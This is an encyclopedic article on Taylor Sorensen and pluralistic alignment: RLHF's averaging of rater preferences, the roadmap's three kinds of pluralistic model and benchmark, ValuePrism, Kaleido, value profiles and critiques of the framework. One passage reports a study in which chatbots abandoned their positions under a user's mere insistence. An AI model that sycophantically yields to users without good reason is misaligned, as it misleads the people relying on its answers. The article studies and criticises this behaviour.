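# Taylor Sorensen and the roadmap for pluralistic alignment of language models

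## Sorensen's career and the problem of aligning models with people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment, a branch of AI alignment research, aims to build AI systems that take differing human values and perspectives into account and treat them as legitimate. Taylor Sorensen, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the subject at the University of Washington in 2025, led the paper that set out its basic definitions. His work deals mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and is motivated by a criticism of how developers train them.

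A chatbot begins as a pretrained model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers therefore use post-training to make it follow instructions and behave as they want. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model to predict those choices, and train the language model further to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

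Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to praise a friend's terrible first novel, to protect her feelings. Ten raters compare two answers. Six prefer the one that recommends the kind lie and four prefer the one that recommends honesty. In a simplified version of RLHF the two answers might then earn scores of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that recommends the lie with probability p earns 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) on average, or 0.4 + 0.2p, and this is highest when p is 1. So training favours a model that recommends the lie every time, and the four dissenting raters leave no trace in what users see. (Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, which softens the effect.)

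In his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) objects that RLHF and similar methods maximise averaged preferences without explicitly considering how much people vary. He sees the same problem in how language datasets are built, since researchers mostly try to minimise disagreement between raters, which they treat as noise. In a guest lecture at Stanford, *Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), he said that most alignment work implicitly assumes a single target of intentions, values and preferences. Li (2026) raises a separate difficulty in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Developers tend to assume that preferences are concrete expressions of values, but a person who likes the flattering answer may still value honesty.

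Sorensen connects the single target to an old dispute in philosophy. Value monists believe there is one basic value, such as happiness, and that honesty and kindness matter only so far as they serve it. On that view, the question about the novel has a best answer, at least in principle, and disagreement among the raters is at most evidence of what that answer is. Value pluralists believe there are many basic values that cannot all be reduced to one, so honesty and kindness can conflict with no common unit for comparing them. Sorensen argues that alignment researchers who assume everyone has the same values have taken the monist side.

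That step is open to question. People could disagree even if monism were true, since some might have misjudged which answer makes the friend happier. Even a single rater can feel torn between honesty and kindness. And an engineer may average ratings because it is easy, without having any theory of value in mind.

The practical case for pluralism survives this objection because most of it does not depend on the metaphysics. Sorensen argues that pluralistic systems would work for more people, support differences in how people think, and resist over-optimisation towards one crude measure. He also hopes they would guard against value capture, in which people who deal with a large institution adopt its simplified goals in place of their own. In the Stanford lecture he added a political argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a modern democracy contains incompatible but reasonable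 moral and religious doctrines. If Rawls is right, a model that serves a whole society has to do so while its members disagree.

Language models are convenient for trying this out because a model has to represent many points of view to predict text by millions of writers, and people can state their values to it in ordinary language.

### Choosing a prompt without an answer key

Sorensen completed his undergraduate degree in applied and computational mathematics at Brigham Young University in 2021. A deep learning class with David Wingate drew him to machine learning. According to his CV, he worked in Wingate's laboratory from April 2020 to September 2022, on projects ranging from controlling soft robots to rewording messages with GPT-3, an early large language model.

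One paper from those years dealt with a practical nuisance. Two wordings of the same request could give very different accuracy, and finding the better one normally took a set of examples with known answers. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, proposed a way to choose without them. They worked with templates, fixed wordings with a gap for the data, such as a question about whether a film review is positive or negative with a space for the review. For each template they ran a sample of inputs through the model, recorded the probability of each possible answer, and computed the mutual information between the input X and the answer Y:

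I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two possible answers, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. To get H(Y), the researchers averaged the model's answer probabilities over all the inputs and took the entropy of that average. To get H(Y|X), they calculated the entropy for each input separately and averaged the results. A template scores well when the model gives one answer a high probability on each input, but that answer varies between inputs. The table shows the calculation for two film reviews, with the probability of "positive" before the slash and "negative" after it.

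| Template | Review 1 | Review 2 | H(Y) | H(Y\|X) | I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90/10 | 10/90 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B | 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| C | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D | 10/90 | 90/10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Template B makes the model favour "positive" whatever the review contains, and template C leaves it undecided both times, so both correctly score zero. Template D shows the method's weakness. If the first review is favourable and the second is not, A gets both right and D gets both wrong, but their scores are identical. Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the input, and the answer may depend on something irrelevant, such as the length of the review.

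The researchers had reason to expect that more confident answers would usually be more accurate. Earlier work had found that large networks are well calibrated after about one pass through their training data, meaning that answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. They calculated that GPT-3 had made 1.57 passes on average.

They tested the idea on eight datasets covering seven kinds of task, with 20 handwritten templates for each dataset, and on eight models with 124 million to 175 billion parameters. On the largest model, a version of GPT-3, the template with the highest mutual information closed on average 90% of the accuracy gap between the average template and the best one, and on three of the eight datasets it was the best one. Even with two unlabelled examples, the method found a template far better than average. With so few examples, it also did better than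 choosing a template by its accuracy on labelled examples, although choosing by accuracy was often better when more labelled examples were available.

Results were weaker on small models and on two of the datasets, COPA and WiC. In COPA, the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event; in WiC, it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Apart from the largest model on COPA, no template did significantly better than guessing, so selecting among them could help little. Even on the largest model, the good result on these two datasets depended on a single template. As a safeguard, Sorensen and colleagues suggested combining the answers from the five highest-scoring templates, which did at least as well as combining all 20 in every case but one, with a quarter of the computation. They also warned against using the method on a task without some idea of how much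 mutual information is enough for that task.

The method suits tasks with one right answer, but its formula creates a further problem for questions on which people disagree, like the one about the friend's novel. It favors templates that make the model understate the disagreement. If people split 60/40 on one such question and 40/60 on another, a template that led the model to reproduce those splits would score about 0.03 bits. A template that exaggerated them to 90/10 and 10/90 would score 0.53.

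### An experiment on political conversation

Sorensen was also one of eight equal contributors to a project from Wingate's laboratory on disagreement between people. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people to discuss gun laws online with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, one partner received suggestions from GPT-3 for rewording messages to be more polite or to acknowledge the other's view. The other partner rated the quality of the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, and scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents (about 6 points higher after all four suggestions). The suggestions did not change opinions of gun laws any more than ordinary chats did, and the researchers found no lasting effect nearly three months later.

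Argyle and colleagues counted a conversation as good if people felt understood and respected, whether or not they came to agree. Sorensen later asked for a similar attitude from AI systems in general. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) is about AI agents that go beyond rewording and join a human discussion as speakers.

### The doctorate and the name of the field

In September 2022 Sorensen moved to the University of Washington to work under Yejin Choi. Much of his dissertation grew out of work with colleagues elsewhere. During an internship at the Allen Institute for AI in the summer of 2023, he worked on Value Kaleidoscope, a project on the values, rights and duties at stake in everyday situations. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which established his reputation, defined three kinds of pluralistic model and three kinds of benchmark.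 He then worked at Google DeepMind from July to December 2024 on value profiles, short descriptions of the values that would explain one person's judgments. Spectrum Tuning, a post-training method meant to keep models steerable and varied in their answers, followed in 2025.

Sorensen states in his dissertation that he and his co-authors coined the term "pluralistic alignment". In the same footnote he credits "fantastic prior work" that had already started on the problem, and limits their contribution to the name, a set of broadly applicable definitions, a research agenda and a comparison of previously separate approaches. The people he thanks for inspiring him include Shibani Santurkar and Esin Durmus, who had compared language models' answers with opinion surveys, and the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He is right to limit the claim, since similar efforts are also called collective alignment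 and democratic alignment, as Kasirzadeh (2024) pointed out in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*.

### humans& and the January 2026 post

Sorensen joined the AI start-up humans& in November 2025. A later version of his CV lists him as a member of technical staff and part of the founding team. His colleagues there include Noah Goodman, a co-author on value profiles, and Niloofar Mireshghallah, a co-author of the roadmap. In a January 2026 post, *On joining humans&*, he wrote that a year earlier he had leaned towards staying in academic research and would have thought joining a start-up unlikely. He changed his mind because of the company's mission, and he set out four beliefs that had made it attractive to him, noting that his colleagues might not share them.

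Sorensen's doctoral work is based on his conviction that differences between people are "a feature, not a bug" and that developers should build AI to support them. Science and democracy both depend on people who start from different hunches and goals. He writes that most current training assumes a well-specified correct answer and so prepares models badly for both. He would like AI to guide discussions, find consensus and gather information from thousands of people.

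Sorensen also argues that modern AI is so good at maximising whatever objective it is given that developers must choose the objective with great care, and he thinks it should be human flourishing. He compares chatbots tuned to please users with social media tuned for engagement. Choosing flourishing as the objective is in slight tension with his criticism of single targets, since it could become one more number to maximise. His examples reduce this tension because he would ask whether a system helps people reach their own stated goals and whether they still feel good about it days later, and the answers can differ from person to person. He admits that such things are much harder to optimise for.

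Sorensen also believes AI should increase human agency wherever possible, and he is wary of the push towards systems that work for longer and longer without supervision. He writes that this may suit perfectly specified tasks, but that people often discover what they want only while working on a project. He would prefer a patient tutor that questions a student to a model that writes the finished essay.

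Sorensen was least confident in his claim about creativity. He suspected that new ideas often come from one person's unusual combination of experiences, and that society would be more creative if people brought those experiences to their work with AI. He offered several guesses about what models lacked, including that reinforcement learning removes too much of the variety in their output. He expected, "for now", that the most creative leaps would still involve humans in some way, but he limited this judgment to the models of January 2026.

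### The workshops

Researchers in pluralistic alignment have met at two workshops, each attached to a major machine learning conference. The *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* took place at NeurIPS in December 2024, with Melanie Mitchell and Michael Bernstein among the keynote speakers. Its official page lists nine organizers, including Mitchell Gordon, a co-author of the roadmap, and Amy Zhang, later a member of Sorensen's dissertation committee, but not Sorensen himself.

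Sorensen did help organize the next workshop, the *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, which ICML scheduled for July 11, 2026, in Seoul. Its site, *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), lists him as one of nine organizers, four of whom had also organized the NeurIPS event. The call for papers extended well beyond machine learning to voting-like methods of aggregation, privacy, law, and what to do when a pluralistic system represents values that some cultural groups find offensive. The first topic listed under philosophy was still the definition of pluralistic alignment.

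## Three kinds of pluralistic model and three kinds of benchmark

In the 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues defined three ways a chatbot can be pluralistic. It can lay out several views, argue for whichever view the user picks, or give answers that vary as much as the public's do. They also defined three kinds of benchmark that could reward pluralism. One of their examples is the question of whether a government may moderate what people post on social media.

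### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues first separate correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions from above, for example for safety. The window for a question x is the set of all reasonable answers:

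W(x) = {y ∈ Y | (x, y) ∈ R}

Here Y is the set of possible answers and R is the set of question-and-answer pairs that count as reasonable. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if its response to a question x covers every answer in the window W(x) and nothing outside it, so that M(x) = W(x). Suppose there are three reasonable answers to whether social media should be moderated: no, because moderation endangers free speech; yes, but only against threats and terrorism; and yes, against false information too. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all three in one response.

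Giving advice is an obvious use, since models often confidently recommend one course of action and then a different one when asked again. The main risk is false balance, where developers draw the window too wide and the model presents a weak claim as equal to a strong one. This mistake is easy to make because the definition can count an answer as reasonable just because it is popular, and some popular beliefs are false. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models struggle to do this.

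Steerable pluralism starts from a set A of attributes, which may be values, schools of thought or groups of people. Given a question x and an attribute a, the model's response M(x, a) must faithfully reflect a. For example, the model opposes content moderation when asked to answer as a civil libertarian, but supports removing threats when asked to put public safety first. This is useful for customisation, as in a writing assistant that works within its user's outlook. But someone has to decide which attributes to permit, and Sorensen and colleagues admit that this choice can be as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable. Broad attributes also encourage stereotypes, since "answer as a Japanese person" ignores much of the disagreement among Japanese people.

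A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If 50% of a country's adults oppose all content moderation, 30% accept it only against threats and 20% accept it against false information too, the model should give those answers in the same proportions when asked many times. Researchers could use such a model to pilot a survey before paying for real respondents. For a general chatbot, though, it is unclear which population the model should match. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, unless developers filter them out.

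These definitions can conflict. If users ask about social media 100 times, the Overton-pluralistic model gives its three-part response every time. The distributionally pluralistic model gives the free-speech answer about 50 times, and a user who asks only once sees a single view. No model can do both with the same prompt. Steering can also conflict with Overton pluralism, because a model that faithfully answers as a civil libertarian leaves out the case for moderation. A developer could still build one model that surveys the options by default and takes a side on request, since the two requests are different inputs. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett argue that alignment training already replaces distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism, by combining in one long response what the pretrained model spread over several.

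### Three kinds of benchmark

Most benchmarks measure a single objective. A multi-objective benchmark reports several scores separately and ranks models by Pareto improvement. One model is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose three models score (7, 5), (7, 6) and (9, 3) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The second model is a Pareto improvement on the first. Neither the second nor the third improves on the other, so both stay at the top of the leaderboard. Adding objectives tends to leave more models at the top. Anyone who wants a single winner must choose a commensurating function, a rule for combining the scores into one number, and state it openly.

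A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can follow several such rules. Sorensen and colleagues suggest steering the model to each rule f in turn, scoring the steered model M_f by that rule, and adding up the results:

Σ f(M_f), summed over every rule f in the set F

For example, one rule might weight freedom at 0.2 and security at 0.8, and a second rule might reverse those weights. A model that can move between freedom and security scores of (2, 9) and (9, 2) gets 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6 under the first rule and 7.6 under the second, for a total of 15.2. A model fixed at (6, 6) gets 6 under each rule, for a total of 12.

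However, the sum mixes steerability with general quality. A fixed model at (8, 8) would total 16 and beat the steerable one, even though steering has no effect on it. It would also meet the roadmap's formal condition for steerability, which requires only that a model steered towards a rule score at least as well on that rule as it would if steered towards any other. A benchmark designer who cares about steering should therefore also report how much steering changes the scores.

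Jury-pluralistic benchmarks model each rater, or juror, separately. Each juror j_i gives a response a number, and a welfare function w combines the numbers. The roadmap offers a family of such functions, in which α sets how much inequality between jurors counts against a response:

w_α = ((1/n) Σ j_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

w_1 = (j_1 × j_2 × … × j_n)^(1/n)

Suppose two jurors rate answer A at 9 and 1, and both rate answer B at 4.

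| α | What it computes | A (9, 1) | B (4, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average | 5 | 4 | A |
| 0.5 | In between | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 3 | 4 | B |
| → ∞ | Worst-off juror | 1 | 4 | B |

Averaging, as in the simplified RLHF example of the friend's novel, corresponds to α = 0. Much of the method's appeal is that a designer who prefers another value has to say so. The method suits projects that look for agreement between people who often disagree, such as Twitter's Community Notes. Estimating each juror's ratings can take a lot of data, and jurors may use the scale differently. If the second juror used numbers three times as large, A would be rated (9, 3) and B (4, 12), and B would win on the average too.

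### Values without a common unit

Value pluralists who think values are incommensurable, meaning they share no common unit, would reject the weights in the trade-off steerable benchmark, because weights of 0.2 for freedom and 0.8 for security make one point of security worth exactly four points of freedom. A jury-pluralistic benchmark assumes a common unit twice, first when each juror reduces everything they value about a response to one number, and again when the welfare function trades one juror's number against another's. Sorensen and colleagues concede that both benchmarks are incompatible with incommensurability, and add that most of machine learning is too.

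Multi-objective benchmarks largely avoid weighing values such as freedom and security against each other, since identifying a Pareto improvement doesn't require it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives a reason to think this only postpones the problem. A system that acts must choose among options that have no Pareto improvement. It can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time, which is impractical at scale. A choice does have to be made, but making one does not prove that the values share a common unit. People choose between keeping a promise to a friend and visiting a sick parent without working out an exchange rate. A benchmark, unlike a system that acts, can also report the scores and leave the choice to whoever deploys the model.

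### Measuring and training Overton pluralism

The roadmap proposed Overton pluralism without testing any model for it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Sorensen co-authored, provided a way to measure it. A model's score on a question is the share of viewpoints in the Overton window that its response covers, and its overall score is the average across questions.

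To estimate the window, they recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three of 60 questions, 15 of them political and the rest on subjects such as family and religion. Participants wrote their own view and voted on at least ten statements by others. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well responses from eight language models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it was at least 4.

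Adjusted for differences between questions, scores ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. Only Gemma differed significantly from the average. When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score was still only 0.687. The rankings also depended on the subject. The model o4-mini did best on the political questions and significantly worse than average on the others, while DeepSeek V3 did the opposite.

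These low scores partly reflect how the researchers built the window. About 60 people answered each question, and on the firing of government workers they fell into 19 groups averaging about three people each. DeepSeek R1 covered seven of the groups, for a score of 0.37, but those seven contained 80% of the participants. The roadmap's definition refers to "significant swaths of the population", which hardly describes groups of a few people, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version weighted by group size. The models averaged 0.48 on it, which is still poor, since a model that covered only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524.

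Because human studies are slow and expensive, the researchers also tested an automated judge on the political questions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other responses, and asked it to predict the missing rating. The resulting model rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.88 on average. This figure overstates the judge's accuracy, because the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time and kept the real ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their published predicted scores gives a correlation of about 0.26 with the human ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The judge's scores for three newer models (0.348 for Grok-4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro) are therefore rough estimates.

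Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) also tried to train for this property in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They started from ValuePrism, Sorensen's dataset of values tied to everyday situations, and prepared at least five distinct perspectives for each situation. During training, the model writes several responses to a situation, and a program matches the perspectives in each response one-to-one with the prepared ones. Training reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. If a response lists four perspectives, two of them near-duplicates, and matches three of five prepared ones, it earns 3/5 for coverage and 3/4 for uniqueness. The researchers weight these two scores and add them to a small reward for correct formatting.

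The method worked well on small models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 27.2 on an automatic test of coverage when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without such a request. It then scored 37.4% higher than GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model. But the test situations came from ValuePrism, the same dataset used for training, and a machine wrote the original perspectives, which people only reviewed. A high score therefore shows that the model covers ValuePrism's list of perspectives, which may differ from the public's views. Fu and colleagues also report good results on Poole-Dayan's benchmark, which is better evidence because its viewpoints come from people.

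### Objections to the framework

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, warns of "pluralistic value-washing", where a superficial appeal to pluralism hides an approach that still serves a single set of values. The roadmap's definitions do not rule this out. A company could let users choose between a formal and a chatty tone and call its model steerably pluralistic, because the definition accepts any set of attributes. The best safeguard in the roadmap is its requirement that developers name the attributes, the window or the population, so that outsiders can tell when a claim of pluralism covers very little.

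Kasirzadeh also argues that no single version of value pluralism is the correct one. The roadmap is largely consistent with this view, since it offers several definitions for different uses. It does less to address her concern that pluralistic projects can lack democratic legitimacy. Sorensen and colleagues say outright that they are not trying to settle whom AI should be aligned to.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (May 2026) raise a different problem in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. A model may express many views across all its users and still agree with each user in turn. They wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a claim about, say, health or money, then insists on it without any new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a subset of 100. Annotators judged that Claude had good reason to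 change position in only 18% of the cases where it did, and GPT-4o in only 11%.

The study is small, and its coding rules counted ambiguous cases as giving in. A third of the users' opening claims were broadly correct, so some movement towards the user may have been harmless. But *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* supports the main worry. It compared model responses with the range of claims in real online discussions and found that models covered fewer views once they had information about the user's beliefs.

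Vishwarupe and colleagues call the existing measures necessary but insufficient. The roadmap's definition of Overton pluralism holds up well against this criticism because it applies to every input, and an insistent second message is part of the input. A model that drops reasonable answers under pressure therefore fails the definition, and the fault lies with tests that stop after one message. The definition of distributional pluralism doesn't rule out this failure, because a model can match the public's views on a neutral question and still give in to anyone who states an opinion. None of the definitions covers whether a model had a good reason for changing its position.

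Kazeev and Phan are more hostile in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (June 2026). They argue that many widely held values are bad, and that a model should not adopt them merely because they are common. They cite UNICEF's estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They want fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with pluralism only above that minimum.

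The roadmap already allows safety restrictions on the window and bans on attributes such as hate speech. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge this and endorse Overton pluralism for legitimate disagreements above their floor. The remaining dispute is mostly about which limits to set and how prominently to state them. Their floor is less decisive than it seems. By their count, physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring lawfulness does not exclude it there. Requiring accuracy means a model must report the evidence of harm, but a parent may accept that evidence and still put discipline first.

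In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (August 2026), Ratto, Moturu and Silver argue that the framework's account of society is too thin. In their view, Overton pluralism reduces disagreement to a list, steerable pluralism treats it as a control problem, and distributional pluralism overlooks who has the power to define a population. Their example is a patient with worsening pain who cannot afford more time off work and asks whether to wait six weeks for a specialist. They propose that the system reason from the roles of clinician, patient advocate and clinic administrator, have the roles respond to one another, and apply a stated rule for settling conflicts.

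Part of this fits the roadmap, since a role can serve as a steering attribute and a welfare function is a stated rule for combining judgments. The requirement that perspectives respond to one another is new, because the roadmap's definitions cover only a model's answers, not how it arrived at them. Ratto and colleagues ran no experiment, so it is unknown whether their procedure would give the patient better advice.

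### How researchers use the definitions now

Despite these objections, the three definitions of a pluralistic model are now widely used. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) presents a method for steering models with a few examples. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* extends distributional pluralism to open-ended writing, for which Sorensen and his colleagues had doubted in the roadmap that data on how often people give each answer would exist. It uses a sample of human responses to map the range of what people write, then checks which parts of that range a model's output misses.

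In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) surveyed 70 works available by October 14, 2026. They kept the three definitions and also asked whose preferences count as the standard. Only 29 of the works specified both a kind of pluralism and a real human group to compare the model with. The table classifies those 29 works, some of which appear more than once.

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
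|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The survey's search rules affected these counts, but it still found strikingly little work on Overton pluralism. Opinion surveys with fixed answers give researchers percentages to match, whereas they have to construct an Overton window separately for each question. Wu and Bodhwani note that coverage is only half of what the definition requires. A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can produce, so they would also measure validity, the share of the listed views that people support.

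Their second question matters because a model can be right about a population overall but wrong about every group in it. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts 50% overall, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

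## Modelling particular values and particular people

To steer a model towards a value, a developer needs the model to identify what that value implies in a given case. A model steered towards convenience, for example, should mention the longer journey when a user asks about biking to work. Sorensen's first large project on pluralism, which came before the roadmap, collected such connections between values and situations.

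For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) started with 1.3 million entries that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier AI system that gave moral verdicts. They kept 31,000 situations and prompted GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties relevant to each. They defined a value as a good or ideal that people pursue, a right as a claim someone has against others, and a duty as something a person owes. GPT-4 also explained each value, right or duty in a sentence and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it, or able to do either. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, contains 218,000 values, rights and duties and cost $1,043.80 to generate.

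The researchers then trained a much smaller open model, Kaleido, on four tasks. Given a situation such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido can generate a consideration, such as honesty. It can estimate whether a consideration that a user supplies is relevant; economic well-being, for example, is not. It can also estimate valence, meaning whether honesty supports or opposes the lie, and write a short explanation.

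A larger system uses these abilities to produce a full list. It generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates. In his dissertation, Sorensen follows "biking to work instead of driving" through these steps. Non-discrimination scores 0.04 for relevance and drops out. A duty to be environmentally responsible scores 0.99 and a duty to contribute to a cleaner environment 0.98, but their wording is so similar (0.94) that only the first survives. The final list includes four considerations, with these probabilities:

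| Consideration | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be environmentally responsible | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Health and fitness | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Convenience | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Right to choose one's mode of transport | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

Crowdworkers checked a tenth of ValuePrism, and all three annotators approved 91% of those entries. In a test on 200 situations, people compared lists from Kaleido with lists from GPT-4 and preferred those from Kaleido's 11-billion-parameter system 58.3% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter system won 55.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a model of the same size that wrote its whole list in one pass, without filtering.

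Some of this success comes from listing more items. The 11-billion-parameter system averaged 8.3 items and GPT-4 averaged 7. The 3-billion-parameter system won 58.0% when set to give about 11 items and 39.0% when set to give five. But filtering for relevance also helps, since a version without the filter gave about 11 items too and won only 51.9%.

Kaleido's relevance scores are a rough guide to human opinion. They correlated with the share of people who called an entry relevant at 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size. Kaleido learned relevance by distinguishing the entries GPT-4 generated for a situation from entries for other situations, so its scores mostly predict what GPT-4 would list.

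Sorensen and colleagues also used Kaleido to predict where people would disagree. They weighted each consideration's valence by its relevance and combined the results into one verdict. For biking to work, the four considerations in the table give roughly 57% support, 21% opposition and 22% for "either". They measured the uncertainty of each verdict by its entropy, as in Sorensen's work on prompts. Entropy was higher for moral scenarios that another dataset labels as ambiguous, and for social norms that annotators thought most people would not share. Kaleido was not trained on either set of labels. But the labels for social norms record guesses about what other people think, so that part of the test links entropy to expected controversy rather than measured disagreement.

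### Whose values GPT-4 listed

To check whether the dataset reflected more than one group's values, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people, seeking out members of marginalised groups, to judge 683 entries for 100 situations. Participants agreed with an entry 81% of the time. They reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, whereas the crowdworkers who checked quality had suggested an addition only 0.35% of the time. It is hard to tell from these figures how often perspectives were missing, because many participants wrote only "Yes" when asked for a missing perspective, and the crowdworkers may have skipped a question that took effort to answer.

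The researchers ran 32 statistical tests for differences between demographic groups. Two results were significant at the usual 5% threshold. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective, and straight people were less likely. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 32 tests, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

This is weak evidence that ValuePrism represents everyone. The tests could have missed real differences, and they compared only each group's overall rates. Two groups could both accept 81% of the entries while rejecting different ones, and the researchers found a few entries on which people of different political orientations diverged sharply. All the participants lived in the United States. They judged only entries GPT-4 had produced, so a value it never listed could appear in the results only as a comment. The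 researchers found matches in ValuePrism for 40 of the 41 rights they extracted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which suggests breadth, but that text was very likely in GPT-4's training data.

### Inferring a person's values from their ratings

Kaleido connects values to situations but has no information about who holds them. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to add this information in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, using two language models. An encoder reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a value profile that would explain them. A decoder reads only the profile and a new item, and predicts how that person will rate it. For "choosing not to get a vaccine", the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty, and gave "immoral" 94% when the profile put the collective good first.

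The researchers trained only the decoder, a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. If they had also trained the encoder, it might have learned to write text that helped the decoder but meant nothing to a human reader. They got the best profiles by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro.

To measure how much a profile reveals, they trained separate decoders with different information about each rater and tested them on people absent from training. They scored each decoder by its loss, which is lower when the decoder gives a higher probability to the rating a person chose. Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information about the rater, 0.80 with the past ratings and 0.85 with the profile. The ratings then reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile by 0.15, so the profile has kept 75% of the useful information. On the four largest datasets, Gemini's profiles kept over 70%.

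In ValuePrism, one of those four datasets, each "rater" is a value and GPT-4 supplied the labels. The evidence about people therefore comes from the other three, which cover American political opinions, hate speech and toxic chatbot conversations.

A profile loses some information, but a person can read it and correct it. To check that profiles affect predictions sensibly, the researchers gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. It succeeded 80% to 96% of the time, against 50% by chance. They had picked the profiles whose predictions differed most, which made the task easier.

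They also looked for a few profiles that could represent everyone. Their algorithm searches 100 candidates for the few that best predict people's ratings when each person is assigned to the closest one. Two profiles kept 60% of the useful information on toxicity and 51% on political opinions, and eight did about as well as giving every rater a separate profile. The political clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the encoder wasn't given anyone's affiliation. The two toxicity profiles described high and low tolerance for offensive language. Clusters kept much less of the information on hate speech and ValuePrism, where people or values may not fall into a few types.

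### How much demographics reveal

Many developers steer a model by describing a person's demographics, as in "answer as a 60-year-old Catholic woman from Texas". Sorensen and colleagues gave a decoder all the available demographic facts about each rater and found only small, statistically insignificant gains on most datasets. The exception was the political survey, where party and ideology predicted answers well and demographics did better than profiles. Using demographics and profiles together generally gave the best results.

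The toxicity dataset is a hard test of whether demographics are useful because it has only 160 raters. Half are set aside for testing, and a decoder can learn little about the effect of age or ethnicity from the other 80. Other research on demographics is also divided. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites one study that found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education in ratings of offensiveness and politeness, and another that gained nothing from adding demographic information to a model. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), rich combinations of attributes helped substantially, unlike the single attributes that earlier researchers tried.

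These findings can be reconciled. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men find a joke offensive. Someone who guesses each person's reaction from gender alone will be right only 55% of the time. Demographic prompts can therefore be reasonable for estimating a group's average but poor for predicting one member's view. Outside politics, a developer serving an individual would usually do better to use that person's own judgments or stated values.

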